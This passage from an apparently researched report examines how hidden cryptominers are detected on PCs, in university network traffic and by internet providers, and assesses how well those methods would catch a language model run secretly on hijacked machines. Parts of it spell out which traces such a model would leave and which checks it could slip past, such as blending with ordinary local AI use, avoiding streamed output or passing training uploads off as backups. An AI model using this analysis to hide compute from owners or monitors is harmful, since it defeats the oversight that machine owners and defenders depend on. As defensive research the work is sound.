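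The researchers then ran the classifier on the most popular websites. Of the 11,593 that responded, it flagged 982, or 8.5%. That is about seven times as many as the false-positive rate alone would have produced, so either many of these sites were running miners or the rate was wrong. The researchers examined the first ten flagged sites by hand and found no miners. One was a games site that did a lot of computing in the browser, and several others had a lot to load. Three weren't using the processor heavily, and the researchers could not explain why the classifier had flagged them.

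They improved the detector after noticing that a miner loads all the processor's cores almost equally, while ordinary pages load them unevenly. The new version reached 99.7% precision in the laboratory but flagged 83 of 2,341 live sites. Another classifier, which had done slightly worse in the laboratory, flagged only 25. All the flagged sites were apparently harmless, so the laboratory scores didn't show which detector would raise fewer false alarms in practice. The live test also gives no figure for recall, because nobody found a real miner among the flagged sites.

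The obvious weakness is that the harmless examples cover too little of what people run on their computers. The researchers had recorded people browsing, running some Java programs and typing commands, but the web also contains games, animations and enormous news pages. Park's team used five server programs as its harmless examples. A real computer might also render video, compile software or run a game that uses all of the machine's resources. A detector built without examples of such programs may well mistake them for miners, and one adjusted to ignore them may miss some miners too.

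The drop in detection that Kaya and colleagues measured on real endpoints, with far more malware, supports the same conclusion. The laboratory figures show that mining leaves a recognisable trace, but they don't measure how often security software will find it on somebody's laptop.

### What is known from real machines

Defender comes with Windows, so Microsoft can observe an unusually large number of real machines. Microsoft reports that Defender detected cryptojacking software on hundreds of thousands of devices every month in the first seven months of 2022. In the last week of July, it detected one type, miners that misuse legitimate Windows programs, on more than 200,000 devices a day.

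The two figures are consistent only if many of the same devices were counted on more than one day, because 200,000 different devices each day would total about six million in a month. Defender may have repeatedly blocked miners that came back. This is plausible because 40 of the 123 miners in Park's test used the system's scheduler to restart themselves, although that test was on Linux.

With more than a billion Windows devices in use, 200,000 is at most about one in 5,000 of them. This isn't an infection rate, because it leaves out every miner that Defender missed and every computer that uses another antivirus program, and it may include miners that Defender blocked before they did anything. We also can't calculate what share of infected machines somebody finds from a count of detections, because we would need to know how many machines are infected.

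Independent tests of security products are useful for judging whether an attacker gets in, but they also don't measure how long a program that has already got in could keep computing. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST mostly check whether a product stops malware as it arrives, and the better products stop nearly all of it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, re-enacts the methods of known hacking groups and records which steps each EDR product detects.

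Park and colleagues report that WatchDog, one of the miners in their collection, ran undetected for two years. This one case may not be typical, because a miner that owners or security software find within an hour is unlikely to end up in a research paper. But it shows that constant computation doesn't always lead to a miner's detection.

Coverage also varies widely. Large companies often have EDR on most of their computers and staff to read the alerts. A home PC usually has only antivirus software, and its owner has to decide what to do about any alert. Routers and cameras generally can't run either kind of software, but they are also too weak for most AI work. Gaming PCs are the most useful home machines for AI because they have fast graphics cards, and usually only their owners monitor them.

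### When the owner notices

A computer under constant load gets hot, runs its fans faster and uses more electricity, and other programs may stutter. A graphics card that draws 450 watts for eight hours a day uses about 108 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs roughly $18 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household might notice the increase on its bill, but could just as easily attribute it to the weather.

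In April 2013, the software of ESEA, an American online gaming league, began mining Bitcoin on its members' graphics cards while their computers were not in use. Members had installed the program because the league used it to catch cheats. After about two weeks, players noticed that their cards were working hard when they should have been idle, traced the load to the league's program and complained on its forum. The company admitted the mining and blamed an employee. New Jersey's authorities later said that the code had affected about 14,000 computers. The mining had earned less than $4,000. In November 2013, the company agreed to a $1 million settlement, most of it suspended.

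A school district in Arizona took far longer to discover what its computers were doing. According to press reports, an employee who managed technology for the Higley Unified School District had installed SETI@home on some 5,000 school computers, starting in 2000. SETI@home was a volunteer project that used people's computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The installations came out only in 2009, when the district investigated the employee, who resigned. The district put the cost in electricity and worn-out parts at more than $1 million.

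The ESEA miner ran for about two weeks on 14,000 computers, while SETI@home ran for over nine years on 5,000 school computers. Both programs used spare computing power, so the type of load can't explain the difference. Gamers care about their graphics cards, and many keep a temperature reading on the screen. With thousands of gamers affected, only one or two had to find the cause and tell the rest. Teachers may have thought the school computers were slow, but few people expect a school computer to be fast, and the person they would have complained to was the one who had installed the program.

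Neither case involved a break-in by a stranger, and two cases are far too few for an average. They do suggest that an operator who runs a program on many attentive owners' computers risks being discovered by one of them, and that this risk depends little on security software. If each owner had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of tracing the load in a given week, about 14 out of 14,000 owners would trace it every week. An owner who finds a strange program may just delete it, though. The ESEA players also all knew which company to blame and had a forum where they could compare notes, while the victims of an anonymous botnet have neither advantage.

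### What security software can see on a graphics card

The miner detectors described so far concentrate on the main processor. Gomes and Correia left out graphics cards because they had found no browser miners that used them. Intel's technology can run its own model on a graphics unit, but it reads the processor's counters. When an AI model runs on a graphics card, the card does nearly all the arithmetic and the processor mainly sends it data, so the processor's counters would probably show little unusual.

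The operating system can still monitor some of the card's activity. Windows can list which programs are using the card, how busy the card is and how much of its memory each program occupies. A 32-billion-parameter model would stand out in that list, because a program with no visible window would be taking up about 20 of the card's 24 gigabytes. Temperature is another clue. Carreiro, cited by Gomes and Correia, found that miners produce a recognisable pattern of activity on graphics cards as well as on processors.

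The calculation itself is harder to see. In March 2026 the software engineer Ted Gould, who is building an endpoint detection system for graphics cards, spoke about the problem at the Southern California Linux Expo. On the processor, the operating system keeps programs apart and security software monitors what they do. A graphics card runs its own built-in software, exchanges data directly with the rest of the computer, and depends largely on the processor to keep one user's work separate from another's. Malicious code can reach the computer's main memory through the card without the usual checks.

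In the talk, Gould recommended that security teams monitor how programs use a graphics card's memory, looking for patterns that don't fit the card's normal work, and keep a log that an intruder can't secretly alter. Gould called hidden mining "a silent tax on AI budgets" because it takes up expensive hardware that the owner bought for something else.

The talk was about data centres, where a cluster of 2,048 cards can cost more than $70 million, and gave no detection rates. If the owners of such clusters still need somebody to build this kind of monitoring, a gaming PC is unlikely to have it.

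### How much of this would work against AI

A hidden language model would leave several of the same traces as a miner, and some larger ones.

| Trace | Hidden miner | Hidden language model |
|---|---|---|
| Program file | Many antivirus products flag it | Often ordinary, legitimate software |
| Space on disk | A few megabytes | 4 to 20 GB for the model |
| Memory in use | 0.25 to 2 GB | 4 to 24 GB |
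| Load | Constant | Constant if the operator keeps it busy, otherwise in bursts |
| Type of calculation | Hashing, which few other programs do for long | The same arithmetic as any other AI program |
| Signs of a break-in | Unexpected restarts, code inserted into other programs, contact with a command-and-control server | The same |

The size of the model is the biggest advantage for defenders. A 20 GB file on an office laptop is easy to spot if someone checks, but antivirus software would not normally flag a large file that contains only numbers. On a gaming PC, where a single game can take up 100 GB, the owner may never notice it.

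Developers would have to redesign detectors that recognise mining by its calculations before using them to find hidden AI models. The hashing test in Hong and colleagues' study worked because ordinary web pages hardly ever spend long on hashing. The system calls that identified miners in Park's test came from particular mining programs, and software running a language model need not make the same ones. Developers could certainly train a detector to recognise the arithmetic of a neural network, and it might find nearly every hidden model. But it would also flag chatbots that people run on their own computers with programs such as Ollama or LM Studio, photo editors that use AI, and web browsers that come with a small model.

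Zhou and colleagues raised this objection about encryption, and it applies more strongly to AI than to mining. Few people mine Monero on a laptop, so a detector that finds mining has usually found something the owner would want to know about. Running AI on one's own computer is normal, and is becoming more so. A criminal's copy of a model can be the same file as the owner's, running in the same program and doing the same arithmetic, and differ only in who sends the requests and who gets the answers.

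Detecting a hidden model would therefore depend mostly on how it got onto the computer and who controls it. Security software can check whether the owner installed the program, whether it starts by itself, whether it has a window, and where its instructions come from. EDR products already collect such evidence for malware in general. But hidden models lack the distinctive calculation that also helps identify miners, so these products would probably miss a larger share of hidden models than of miners unless developers find a new sign to look for.

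A business can make detection easier by deciding which computers may run AI. It can then investigate any other machine that has a model in memory, and do so quickly if the graphics card is at full load at three in the morning. Many companies already treat mining software this way, since hardly any of them have a reason to allow it. Home users don't keep a list of approved machines, so the best chance of discovery may be an owner who hears the fans and checks which programs are running.

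## Detection in an organisation's network traffic

A company or university can look for hidden miners without installing anything on its computers. Nearly all traffic between its machines and the internet passes through one or a few gateways, where a switch can send a copy of every packet to a monitoring server. The server can record which internal machine contacted which outside address, when and for how long, and how large each packet was. It can read the content of a connection only if the connection is unencrypted. Even on an encrypted connection, a program usually sends the name of the site it is contacting before the encryption starts.

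The amount of traffic limits what the server can do with it. Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MineShark*, describe a detector they ran at their university's gateway in China. An average of 7 gigabits passed through every second, in about 3.2 million simultaneous connections. A terabyte of storage would hold only 13 minutes of traffic from a full 10-gigabit line. The server therefore has to classify connections as they pass, and nobody can later examine packets that it didn't keep.

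### Lists of known mining pools

The simplest check compares every outside address or site name in the traffic with a list of known mining pools. Holz, Perino and colleagues (2020), in *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining*, used this method to measure how often people encountered miners in web pages. They had records of 280 billion encrypted connections from North American university and research networks with more than 100,000 users. In March 2018 they scanned 265 million web domains and found 41,359 that appeared to contain mining code. In the 30 days before the scan, users of the networks had contacted only 441 of those domains, in 4,202 of 8 billion connections.

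Hong and colleagues found that blocklists missed more than half of the websites with hidden miners. Such a list can still stop most of the mining, because most visits go to a few sites and most miners connect to a few pools. Holz and colleagues found that more than 85% of the mining-pool connections they identified went to Coinhive, which supplied websites with mining scripts. They concluded that blocklists protected users better than earlier research had suggested. Their evidence is partly circular, because they could count only connections to domains they already suspected.

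Lists work less well for the miners that Xi and colleagues found, which connected to 105 pool addresses. VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies, had linked only about 30 of these to mining before the university's detector found them. It linked another 35 later, but had still not linked the other 40 when the researchers submitted their paper. Some pools are private, and others are proxies that pass on work from a larger pool, so their addresses may never appear on a public list. Xi and colleagues found more addresses by following the domain names connected with the pools they had detected. The resulting blocklist was about 69% longer than the list of addresses that machines on the campus had contacted.

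### The conversation between miner and pool

Most pools use a protocol called Stratum to exchange jobs and shares with miners. The details vary with the currency, but the messages always follow the same order. They are short text with fixed keywords, so software can recognise an unencrypted mining connection by searching for those words. This gives few false alarms, but searching every packet at a busy gateway takes too long. Xi and colleagues searched at most 20 packets per connection, and only after something else had made the connection suspicious.

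Most pools offer encryption, but only 17.6% of the mining connections that Xi and colleagues recorded used it. The true share on the campus may have been higher, because encrypted connections are harder to find.

Encryption hides a message's contents but hardly changes its length. In an example from Xi and colleagues, a new job arrives in a 302-byte packet, the miner submits a result in 217 bytes, and the pool confirms it in 105. Packets of 66 bytes, which only acknowledge receipt, come between these. The same sizes recur in the same order for as long as the miner runs. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, more than half of the mining packets were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than a tenth of the packets in ordinary traffic.

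The gaps between packets also help reveal mining. A miner takes seconds to find a result, so the few milliseconds a packet spends crossing the network barely change the gaps.

A detector by Caprolu and colleagues calculates statistics of packet sizes and the gaps between packets. MineHunter, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, checks whether a connection carries a packet shortly after each new block appears in the currency's public ledger, since pools send out new jobs at that point. XMR-Ray learns what Stratum traffic looks like from examples of mining alone. According to Sermchaiwong, its developers acknowledged that it might miss miners that depart from the expected protocol. Pools can also change their protocol far more easily than a currency can change its hashing method, so network detectors are easier to make obsolete than detectors that recognise the hashing calculation.

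Xi and colleagues tested several of these detectors on the same recordings. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary mining. For the last column, they sent the mining traffic through common privacy tools, which were absent from the detectors' training data.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall on disguised mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineHunter | 76.5% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| CJ-Sniffer (uses the gaps between incoming packets) | 84.4% | 2.4% | 14.8% |
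| Crypto-Aegis (Caprolu and colleagues) | 87.9% | 0.7% | 67.0% |
| MineShark (Xi and colleagues) | 94.8% | 0.3% | 97.3% |

The team's own detector did best, as one might expect in a test the team designed. Changes in packet size explain the fall in the last column. Caprolu and colleagues had already found that a commercial VPN, an encrypted tunnel often used for privacy, could raise the typical size of packets arriving at a Monero miner from 66 bytes to 1,433. After Xi and colleagues added disguised traffic to the training data, Crypto-Aegis recognised 96.7% of the mining. But that version also raised alarms on more than 30% of the ordinary traffic it examined from their gateway.

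Shi and colleagues add a second step to reduce false alarms. Their software first classifies groups of ten packets. It then contacts the suspicious address, posing as a miner, and checks whether the reply follows Stratum. In the laboratory, the classifier had 99% recall and 99% precision, but the test used roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, and the ordinary traffic came from only 25 users. The results for the second step are more convincing. Of 149 pool addresses, 147 gave a recognisable answer. The other two served browser miners and seemed to require a registered key.

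### Ten months at a university gateway

MineShark, the detector at the Chinese university, also checks its own alarms. It ran on live traffic from March to December 2023 and worked as follows:

1. For every 50 packets of a connection, the software recorded their sizes, directions and gaps, in order. A neural network compared the result with known mining.
2. A single match made the connection suspicious, and the software searched the packets that followed for Stratum's keywords.
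3. The software then considered all suspicious connections to the same outside address. A pool matches the mining pattern over and over, whereas a harmless site usually matches once by chance. If more than 90% of an address's suspicious connections had matched only once, the software dismissed it.
4. It ranked the remaining addresses. Those with long connections, strong matches and few simultaneous visitors from the campus came first.
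5. It contacted up to about 100 addresses a day in the guise of a miner, to see whether a pool would answer.

The later steps were essential because the gateway produced about 10,000 groups of packets a second, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean ten false alarms every second. In practice, the neural network flagged on the order of 100,000 connections a day, and the third step left about 100 addresses.

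Over ten months, MineShark found the 105 pool addresses before the university's commercial security systems did. They took an average of 5 days longer to detect unencrypted mining and 19 days longer to detect encrypted mining. They never found 13 of the addresses. Half of those 13 were in use for at least 26 days, and one was in use for 98 days.

This is the best evidence here about real traffic, but the comparison with the commercial systems is uneven. When one of them found a pool first, it blocked the address, so MineShark had no connections to examine and the pool is not among the 105. The 105 addresses also belong to pools, not infected machines, and some of the miners may have been students or staff using the university's electricity.

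Nobody knows how many pools MineShark missed. Its neural network had a recall of 98.9% on the team's own recordings, but only 82.3% on a test set that included mining found on the campus. Retraining on the new examples raised recall to 93.3%. An update in July 2023 tripled the number of mining addresses found, so earlier versions had probably missed many. The same update raised the share of traffic that the neural network flagged from 0.2% to 2.2%, although its false-positive rate in offline tests had been 0.1%.

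### Looking for machines that behave alike

All of these detectors rely on known features of mining. An older method, proposed in *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008), assumes less about a botnet's task. It searches for groups of machines that both communicate and misbehave in similar ways. This can reveal a botnet because infected machines run the same program and take commands from the same operator, while people use their computers differently.

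BotMiner groups machines in two ways. The first uses a day's flow records. For each internal machine and each outside service it contacted, the software calculates the number of connections per hour, the number of packets per connection, the packet size and the data rate. It groups machines with similar figures even if they contacted different addresses, so it can recognise peer-to-peer botnets, in which each machine may connect to a different set of neighbours. The second groups machines by suspicious acts, such as scanning other computers for weaknesses, sending spam or downloading programs. Machines that are grouped together both ways are probably members of the same botnet.

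Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at a Georgia Tech department in late 2007 and mixed recordings of eight botnets into one day's traffic. BotMiner detected all eight botnets. It found every infected machine in six of them, 258 of 259 in another and three of four in the last. On the ten days without added botnets, it wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day out of several hundred, or about 1% at most. The recordings of three botnets lacked some or all of the malicious acts, so the researchers assumed that a monitor would have noticed those acts. This was reasonable because full versions of two of the programs produced obvious spam or scanning, but the high detection rates partly depend on it.

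The method needs at least two infected machines on the same network because it looks for machines that resemble each other. BotMiner discards any group of suspicious acts with only one member, which also removes many false alarms. If a botnet has infected one computer in 10,000 at random, a company with 1,000 computers has only about a 0.5% chance of having two or more infected machines, while a university with 30,000 has about an 80% chance. Malware that spreads from one office computer to the next would raise those chances. Even on their large campus, Xi and colleagues never saw more than two machines mining with the same pool at the same time.

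A second difficulty is that running an AI model involves no spam or scanning. BotMiner's first grouping might still put together several machines that run the same hidden model, but it would do the same with all the computers that use the same backup program. BotMiner relies on suspicious acts to tell a botnet from ordinary software, and it could detect such acts if an AI botnet also attacked other computers or spread from the machines it had infected.

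Contact with the operator can still reveal a single hijacked machine. *CoCoSpot* (2019) describes a detector that recognises a botnet's control traffic by the lengths of successive messages, even when they are encrypted. In a test with more than 20 botnets and 87,000 connections, it recognised over 88% of the control connections, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It needed examples of each botnet's traffic, so it would not recognise a new botnet. Tekiner and colleagues mention a security company that noticed data going from an Italian bank's network to a known botnet. The malware responsible turned out to be a Bitcoin miner. The contact with the botnet would have been the same clue if the malware had been running a language model.

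### Recognising AI traffic under encryption

Researchers have shown that encrypted AI traffic can reveal the content of a chatbot's answers and which model or agent is in use. Most of this work concerns the privacy of people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot usually sends its answer in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of the pieces. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees use without permission, summarises several results. From encrypted traffic, one team worked out the topic of 53% of a chatbot's answers and reconstructed 27% of them. In a large benchmark, software identified which model had produced the traffic with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, a measure that gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that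 recognises which AI agent somebody is using. It scored 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They mixed these with more than 11,000 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

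Real conversations about money laundering are much rarer than that, so the researchers also projected the results to one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the classifier could still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The second result is weaker than it appears because the published figures suggest a test with only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. For several OpenAI models, projected precision is 100% when the classifier has to find 20% of the target conversations, but 10.5% when it has to find half of them. One false alarm among the 2,300 unrelated conversations would account for the whole drop. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) also warns that laboratory performance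 may not carry over to real networks.

McDonald and Bar Or compared chatbot conversations with one another. An observer who knows that a connection leads to OpenAI already knows that it carries AI traffic, and only has to work out the topic. Someone looking for a hidden model would have to distinguish its traffic from web pages, video calls, email and everything else, without a known address to start from. None of these studies measures how well that works.

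AI run on hijacked computers also may not send its answers in pieces, as chatbots do. Chatbots do this because a person is waiting and reading. If the answers go to another program, the model can send the whole text at once, which leaves much less of a pattern in the traffic. Even among commercial services, McDonald and Bar Or found that those sending several words at a time were often harder to analyse.

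This research would be more useful against malware that sends prompts to a commercial AI service instead of containing a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests an alarm for any program that looks up the address of an AI service and then starts a command line. The alarm requires software on the machine as well as network records, and it would not detect a model that runs on the machine itself.

### How visible each kind of AI work would be

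An organisation that monitors its gateway would probably notice training, or a large model split across machines, more easily than mining. A small model running on a single machine would be harder to notice.

Training stands out by volume. A machine like those in the second Pluralis run uploads about 200 GB a day, at a fairly steady 20 megabits a second. A daily total for each machine, taken from flow records, is enough to detect this. Cloud backups and video uploads can be as large, but a backup normally finishes, and it goes to a company whose name the administrator recognises. Training traffic would go day and night to other participants, many of them at home internet addresses if the botnet consisted of home PCs.

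Methods that make training possible on slow connections also make it harder to detect. If a gaming PC could train a 10-billion-parameter model the way INTELLECT-1's participants did, it would upload nearly 20 GB about every two days. That is still hundreds of times a miner's traffic, but it could pass for a weekly or nightly backup unless somebody checked the destination.

A split model sends less data, but in a more regular pattern. In Snewin's example, each new token requires a hand-off of about 16 kilobytes. At two tokens a second, a machine in the chain would send about 2.8 GB a day, at least 50 times as much as the Monero miner, and always to the same neighbour. The messages would be nearly the same size and arrive in a steady rhythm while the model generated text. Xi and colleagues' neural network uses sizes, gaps and order to recognise mining, so a similar detector might well learn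 to recognise a split model. Its designers could collect examples from volunteer projects, though the software in a real botnet might behave differently.

The download of a model is large but brief. At the Chinese university, a 20 GB download would equal 23 seconds of the gateway's traffic. Game and system updates can be of similar size. An organisation could record which machines fetch files from the well-known websites that distribute models, as Holz and colleagues did for visits to mining domains, and investigate any with no apparent need for a model, such as a receptionist's PC. If the file came from an unfamiliar server, the size of the download would be the main clue. Either way, an administrator has only one chance to notice the download unless the operator replaces the model. Machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning would download new versions regularly, which gives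 the administrator many more chances.

Once installed, a small model produces at most about 17 MB of text a day on a good graphics card, less than the miner's upper limit of 50 MB. Both amounts are too small to stand out from ordinary web traffic, so a detector would have to rely on patterns. The miner is much easier to recognise this way because its messages have fixed sizes and their timing follows that of a public ledger, while prompts and answers can be any length and come at any time. A machine that answers requests may send more text than it receives, the reverse of someone using a chatbot, but one that summarises long documents would receive more than it sends.

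Checking the alarms would also be harder. Shi's and Xi's teams could confirm their suspicions by posing as miners, because Stratum is a public protocol and pools accept connections from anyone. The server behind a hidden model can use a private protocol and ignore unknown clients. Some of MineShark's filtering would still work, since software can dismiss an address that matched only once by chance. But a person would have to investigate the roughly 100 addresses remaining each day, probably by examining the machines that had contacted them.

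For small models, the most promising network evidence is therefore the contact with the operator. A PC that keeps connecting to the same unfamiliar server when nobody is using it is worth investigating, whatever the connection carries. Spotting this pattern requires somebody to keep connection records and have time to read them. Few households do either, so the internet provider is usually the first outside party able to see traffic from the gaming PCs that would be most useful to an operator.

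## Detection and clean-up by internet providers

Internet providers can see traffic from millions of homes and match each address to a customer, but they rarely look for infected machines themselves. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) describes how providers usually rely on security companies, botnet trackers and operators of spam blocklists to report infected addresses, and act once they receive a report. Finding an infected customer is therefore a separate job from removing the infection, and a provider can do one well and the other badly.

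### From a reported address to a repaired device

Since 2016, the malware Mirai has taken over cameras, routers and other small devices, mainly to flood websites with traffic. It gets in by trying factory-set passwords. Once it infects a family's security camera, for example, the camera contacts random internet addresses in search of more devices. Some of those addresses belong to defenders. They may be part of a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a poorly protected device, or a darknet, a range of unused addresses that no legitimate program has a reason to contact. A sinkhole, a server that receives traffic meant for the malware's operator, can also log the camera when it tries to contact that operator.

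Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, followed such cases at a European provider with several million customers. The process went like this:

1. The Shadowserver Foundation listed the home's address in its daily report to the provider.
2. The provider looked up which customer had that address.
3. It moved the customer's line into a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 websites, such as banks, webmail and antivirus companies. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page about the infection. The same advice went out by email.
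4. The customer tried to fix the problem and described the repair in an online form, which restored the connection at once. After two quarantines within 30 days, the customer had to go through the provider's staff instead.
5. Nobody inspected the camera. The provider learned that a repair had failed only if the customer turned up in a later report.

Cases are lost at every stage, starting with the report. This provider acted only on Shadowserver's reports. The darknet recorded around 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's network, but Shadowserver's report contained only about a tenth of them. The share eventually reported was probably higher, because a device missing from one report could appear in the next.

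Matching an IP address to a customer requires good records. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, note that a German household typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. A report that gives the wrong time can therefore point to the wrong household. Some providers also put many customers behind one shared address. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022), based on a survey of providers and workshops with them, reports that the traffic logs needed to identify a customer were not always available.

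The same survey found that most providers sent notices to an email account they had created for the customer at sign-up, which most customers rarely or never opened. Some small providers telephoned or visited customers, but this didn't always work. The account holder could also be a landlord or a parent with no control over the infected device. Many customers who did get the message didn't understand the risk or didn't believe in it. Some suspect a scam, so *Use of a Walled Garden*, guidelines from the industry group M3AAWG, requires the quarantine page to show proof that it is genuine, such as the customer's account number.

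A customer who believes the notice still has to find the right device. Because all the devices in a home share one public address, the provider in the Mirai study could say only that one of them was infected. Even with internet-wide scans, the researchers could identify the type of device in 36% of cases. About a third of the quarantined customers mentioned running a virus scanner on their PC, which doesn't clean an infected camera.

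### How much quarantine helps

Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers newly reported to have Mirai infections to three groups. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no infection reappeared in the study's data during the following 21 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
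| Quarantined the line and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Sent an email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email alone made no measurable difference to clean-up, and only half of the emailed customers interviewed later remembered getting the message. Quarantine did help, and the difference from the group without a notice is unlikely to be due to chance, though the groups were small. Of the quarantined customers, 92% got rid of the infection, about 18 percentage points more than in the group without a notice, so most would have done so anyway. Quarantine also cut the typical infection from nearly three days to about one.

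Many infections ended by themselves because Mirai usually stays in a device's working memory, and switching the device off removes it. Business customers of the same provider, who got no notices, did worse, probably because their devices ran around the clock. After 14 days, 58% were clean, and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

A restart doesn't fix the weak password, so the malware can infect the device again. In the researchers' laboratory, six of seven devices caught Mirai again after a restart, on average within 2 to 47 minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only 5% reappeared in the data over the next five months. Many had unplugged a device or changed a password, but that can't explain why customers who had received no notice also stayed clean. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

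Later research on notified customers found that 92% carried out at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24% carried out all of them. Following the advice made a successful clean-up more likely, while a second kind of malware on the device made it much less likely. *Tell Me You Fixed It* describes the quarantine of customers whose home servers were not infected but could be misused in flooding attacks. Of those quarantined, 87% fixed the problem, even though they could restore their own connections without doing so.

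Quarantine is unpopular with providers because it costs them money and mostly benefits other people. About half of the customers quarantined for Mirai infections called the help desk. Some ran a small business from home and could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. By 2012, Comcast, an American provider, had chosen a milder approach. It showed customers a browser pop-up with instructions for removing the malware and offered a technician for $100.

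### Why PCs take longer to clean

Cameras and routers are too weak for most AI work, so the results for PCs are more relevant. PC malware normally saves itself to the disk and starts again with the computer. A hidden language model would do the same, because otherwise the PC would have to download 4 to 20 GB after every restart. Unlike camera owners, PC owners can install security software.

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 home customers between April and October 2017, mainly for PC malware. Customers could release themselves from their first two quarantines, and about two-thirds did. Of these, 71% had removed the infection during their first quarantine. Among those quarantined again, 48% were clean after the second. Customers who contacted the provider's staff, or who waited 30 days for an automatic release, were more likely to have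 removed the infection than those who released themselves.

These rates are lower than the 92% for Mirai. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the customers would have cleaned their PCs without being cut off. The outcome also depended on sinkhole reports, so a customer would have counted as clean if a hidden program stopped contacting the sinkhole but stayed on the PC.

There is a much longer record of PCs infected with the Conficker worm, most of which nobody quarantined. Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected PC tried to contact 250 new domain names a day for instructions, and later versions generated 50,000 a day. An alliance of companies and researchers registered or blocked the names and directed many of the connection attempts to sinkholes. The operators eventually abandoned the botnet, but the infected PCs kept trying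 to connect.

Asghari and colleagues analysed the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They used the average number of addresses per hour to avoid repeatedly counting a PC that changed its address every day. After a peak around the end of 2010, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country, with declines ranging from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

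At a decline of 37% a year, the number of infected machines halves in 18 months and falls to about 6% of the original after six years. This is a net figure, because Conficker could keep infecting new PCs through office networks and USB sticks without its operators' help. It also reflects how little pressure owners were under to clean their machines, since a worm without an operator does them no obvious harm.

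By late 2011, six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national anti-botnet programmes. These typically collected reports of infections, passed them to providers and offered customers help with removal. Asghari's team found no sign that Conficker declined any faster in those countries. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands said that they had sent Conficker reports to the providers, who may have ignored them because the botnet was no longer a threat. That would have been a mistake, because 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent and dangerous botnet, were also in the Conficker logs. (The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.)

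In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. Its remaining victims were apparently people who rarely replaced or updated their computers. Owners of gaming PCs tend to replace and update theirs more often, so a botnet of powerful home machines might shrink faster than Conficker did. But it would have an active operator who could infect new machines to replace the lost ones.

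Malware can outlast its operator on small devices as well. An update in late 2023 seemed to have shut down Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and cameras, but it was still active more than two years later.

### A few providers hold many of the infected machines

A handful of the world's thousands of internet providers could make a large difference. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed 63 billion messages and connection attempts that reached a spam trap from 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. A spam trap is an internet domain with no genuine email users. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so the researchers treated each address as a sign of an infected machine. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 providers accounted for more than half.

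Some of this concentration reflects the providers' size. But providers with similar numbers of customers often differed a hundredfold in the number of spam-sending addresses, and large providers did slightly better for their size than small ones. The data leave out infected machines that sent no spam, which might include PCs running a hidden model. They also make providers that blocked direct email from home connections look cleaner than they were.

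Mirai infections were similarly uneven across providers. Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues tracked them at 342 providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020 in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (2021). Providers of comparable size could differ a thousandfold in infections. Many had closed the network ports that Mirai used to spread, but this had no significant effect. General clean-up work seemed to matter more. The quarter of providers that had most reduced other malware on small devices had 48% fewer Mirai infections than the bottom quarter. When providers were ranked by their reduction of PC malware instead, the difference was 29%. The researchers could not observe what each provider actually did, so customers' own actions may explain some of these differences.

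A provider may contact only a tiny share of its infected customers. Van Eeten's team cites a provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers at the time put the infection rate at around 5%, or 200,000 machines. Even at 1%, 40,000 would have been infected, and the provider would have contacted at most 2.5% of those customers each month. These figures date from 2008 to 2010 and the infection rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is large at either rate.

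Programmes of this kind continue. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that in Japan the government, a national research institute and internet providers look for devices that criminals could misuse and notify their owners. It also describes a website where people can check their own homes for infected devices, whichever provider they use. Such a service avoids the problem of unread email but reaches only people who already suspect something. The effort to notify Sality's victims in 2026 also relied on Shadowserver's work with providers.

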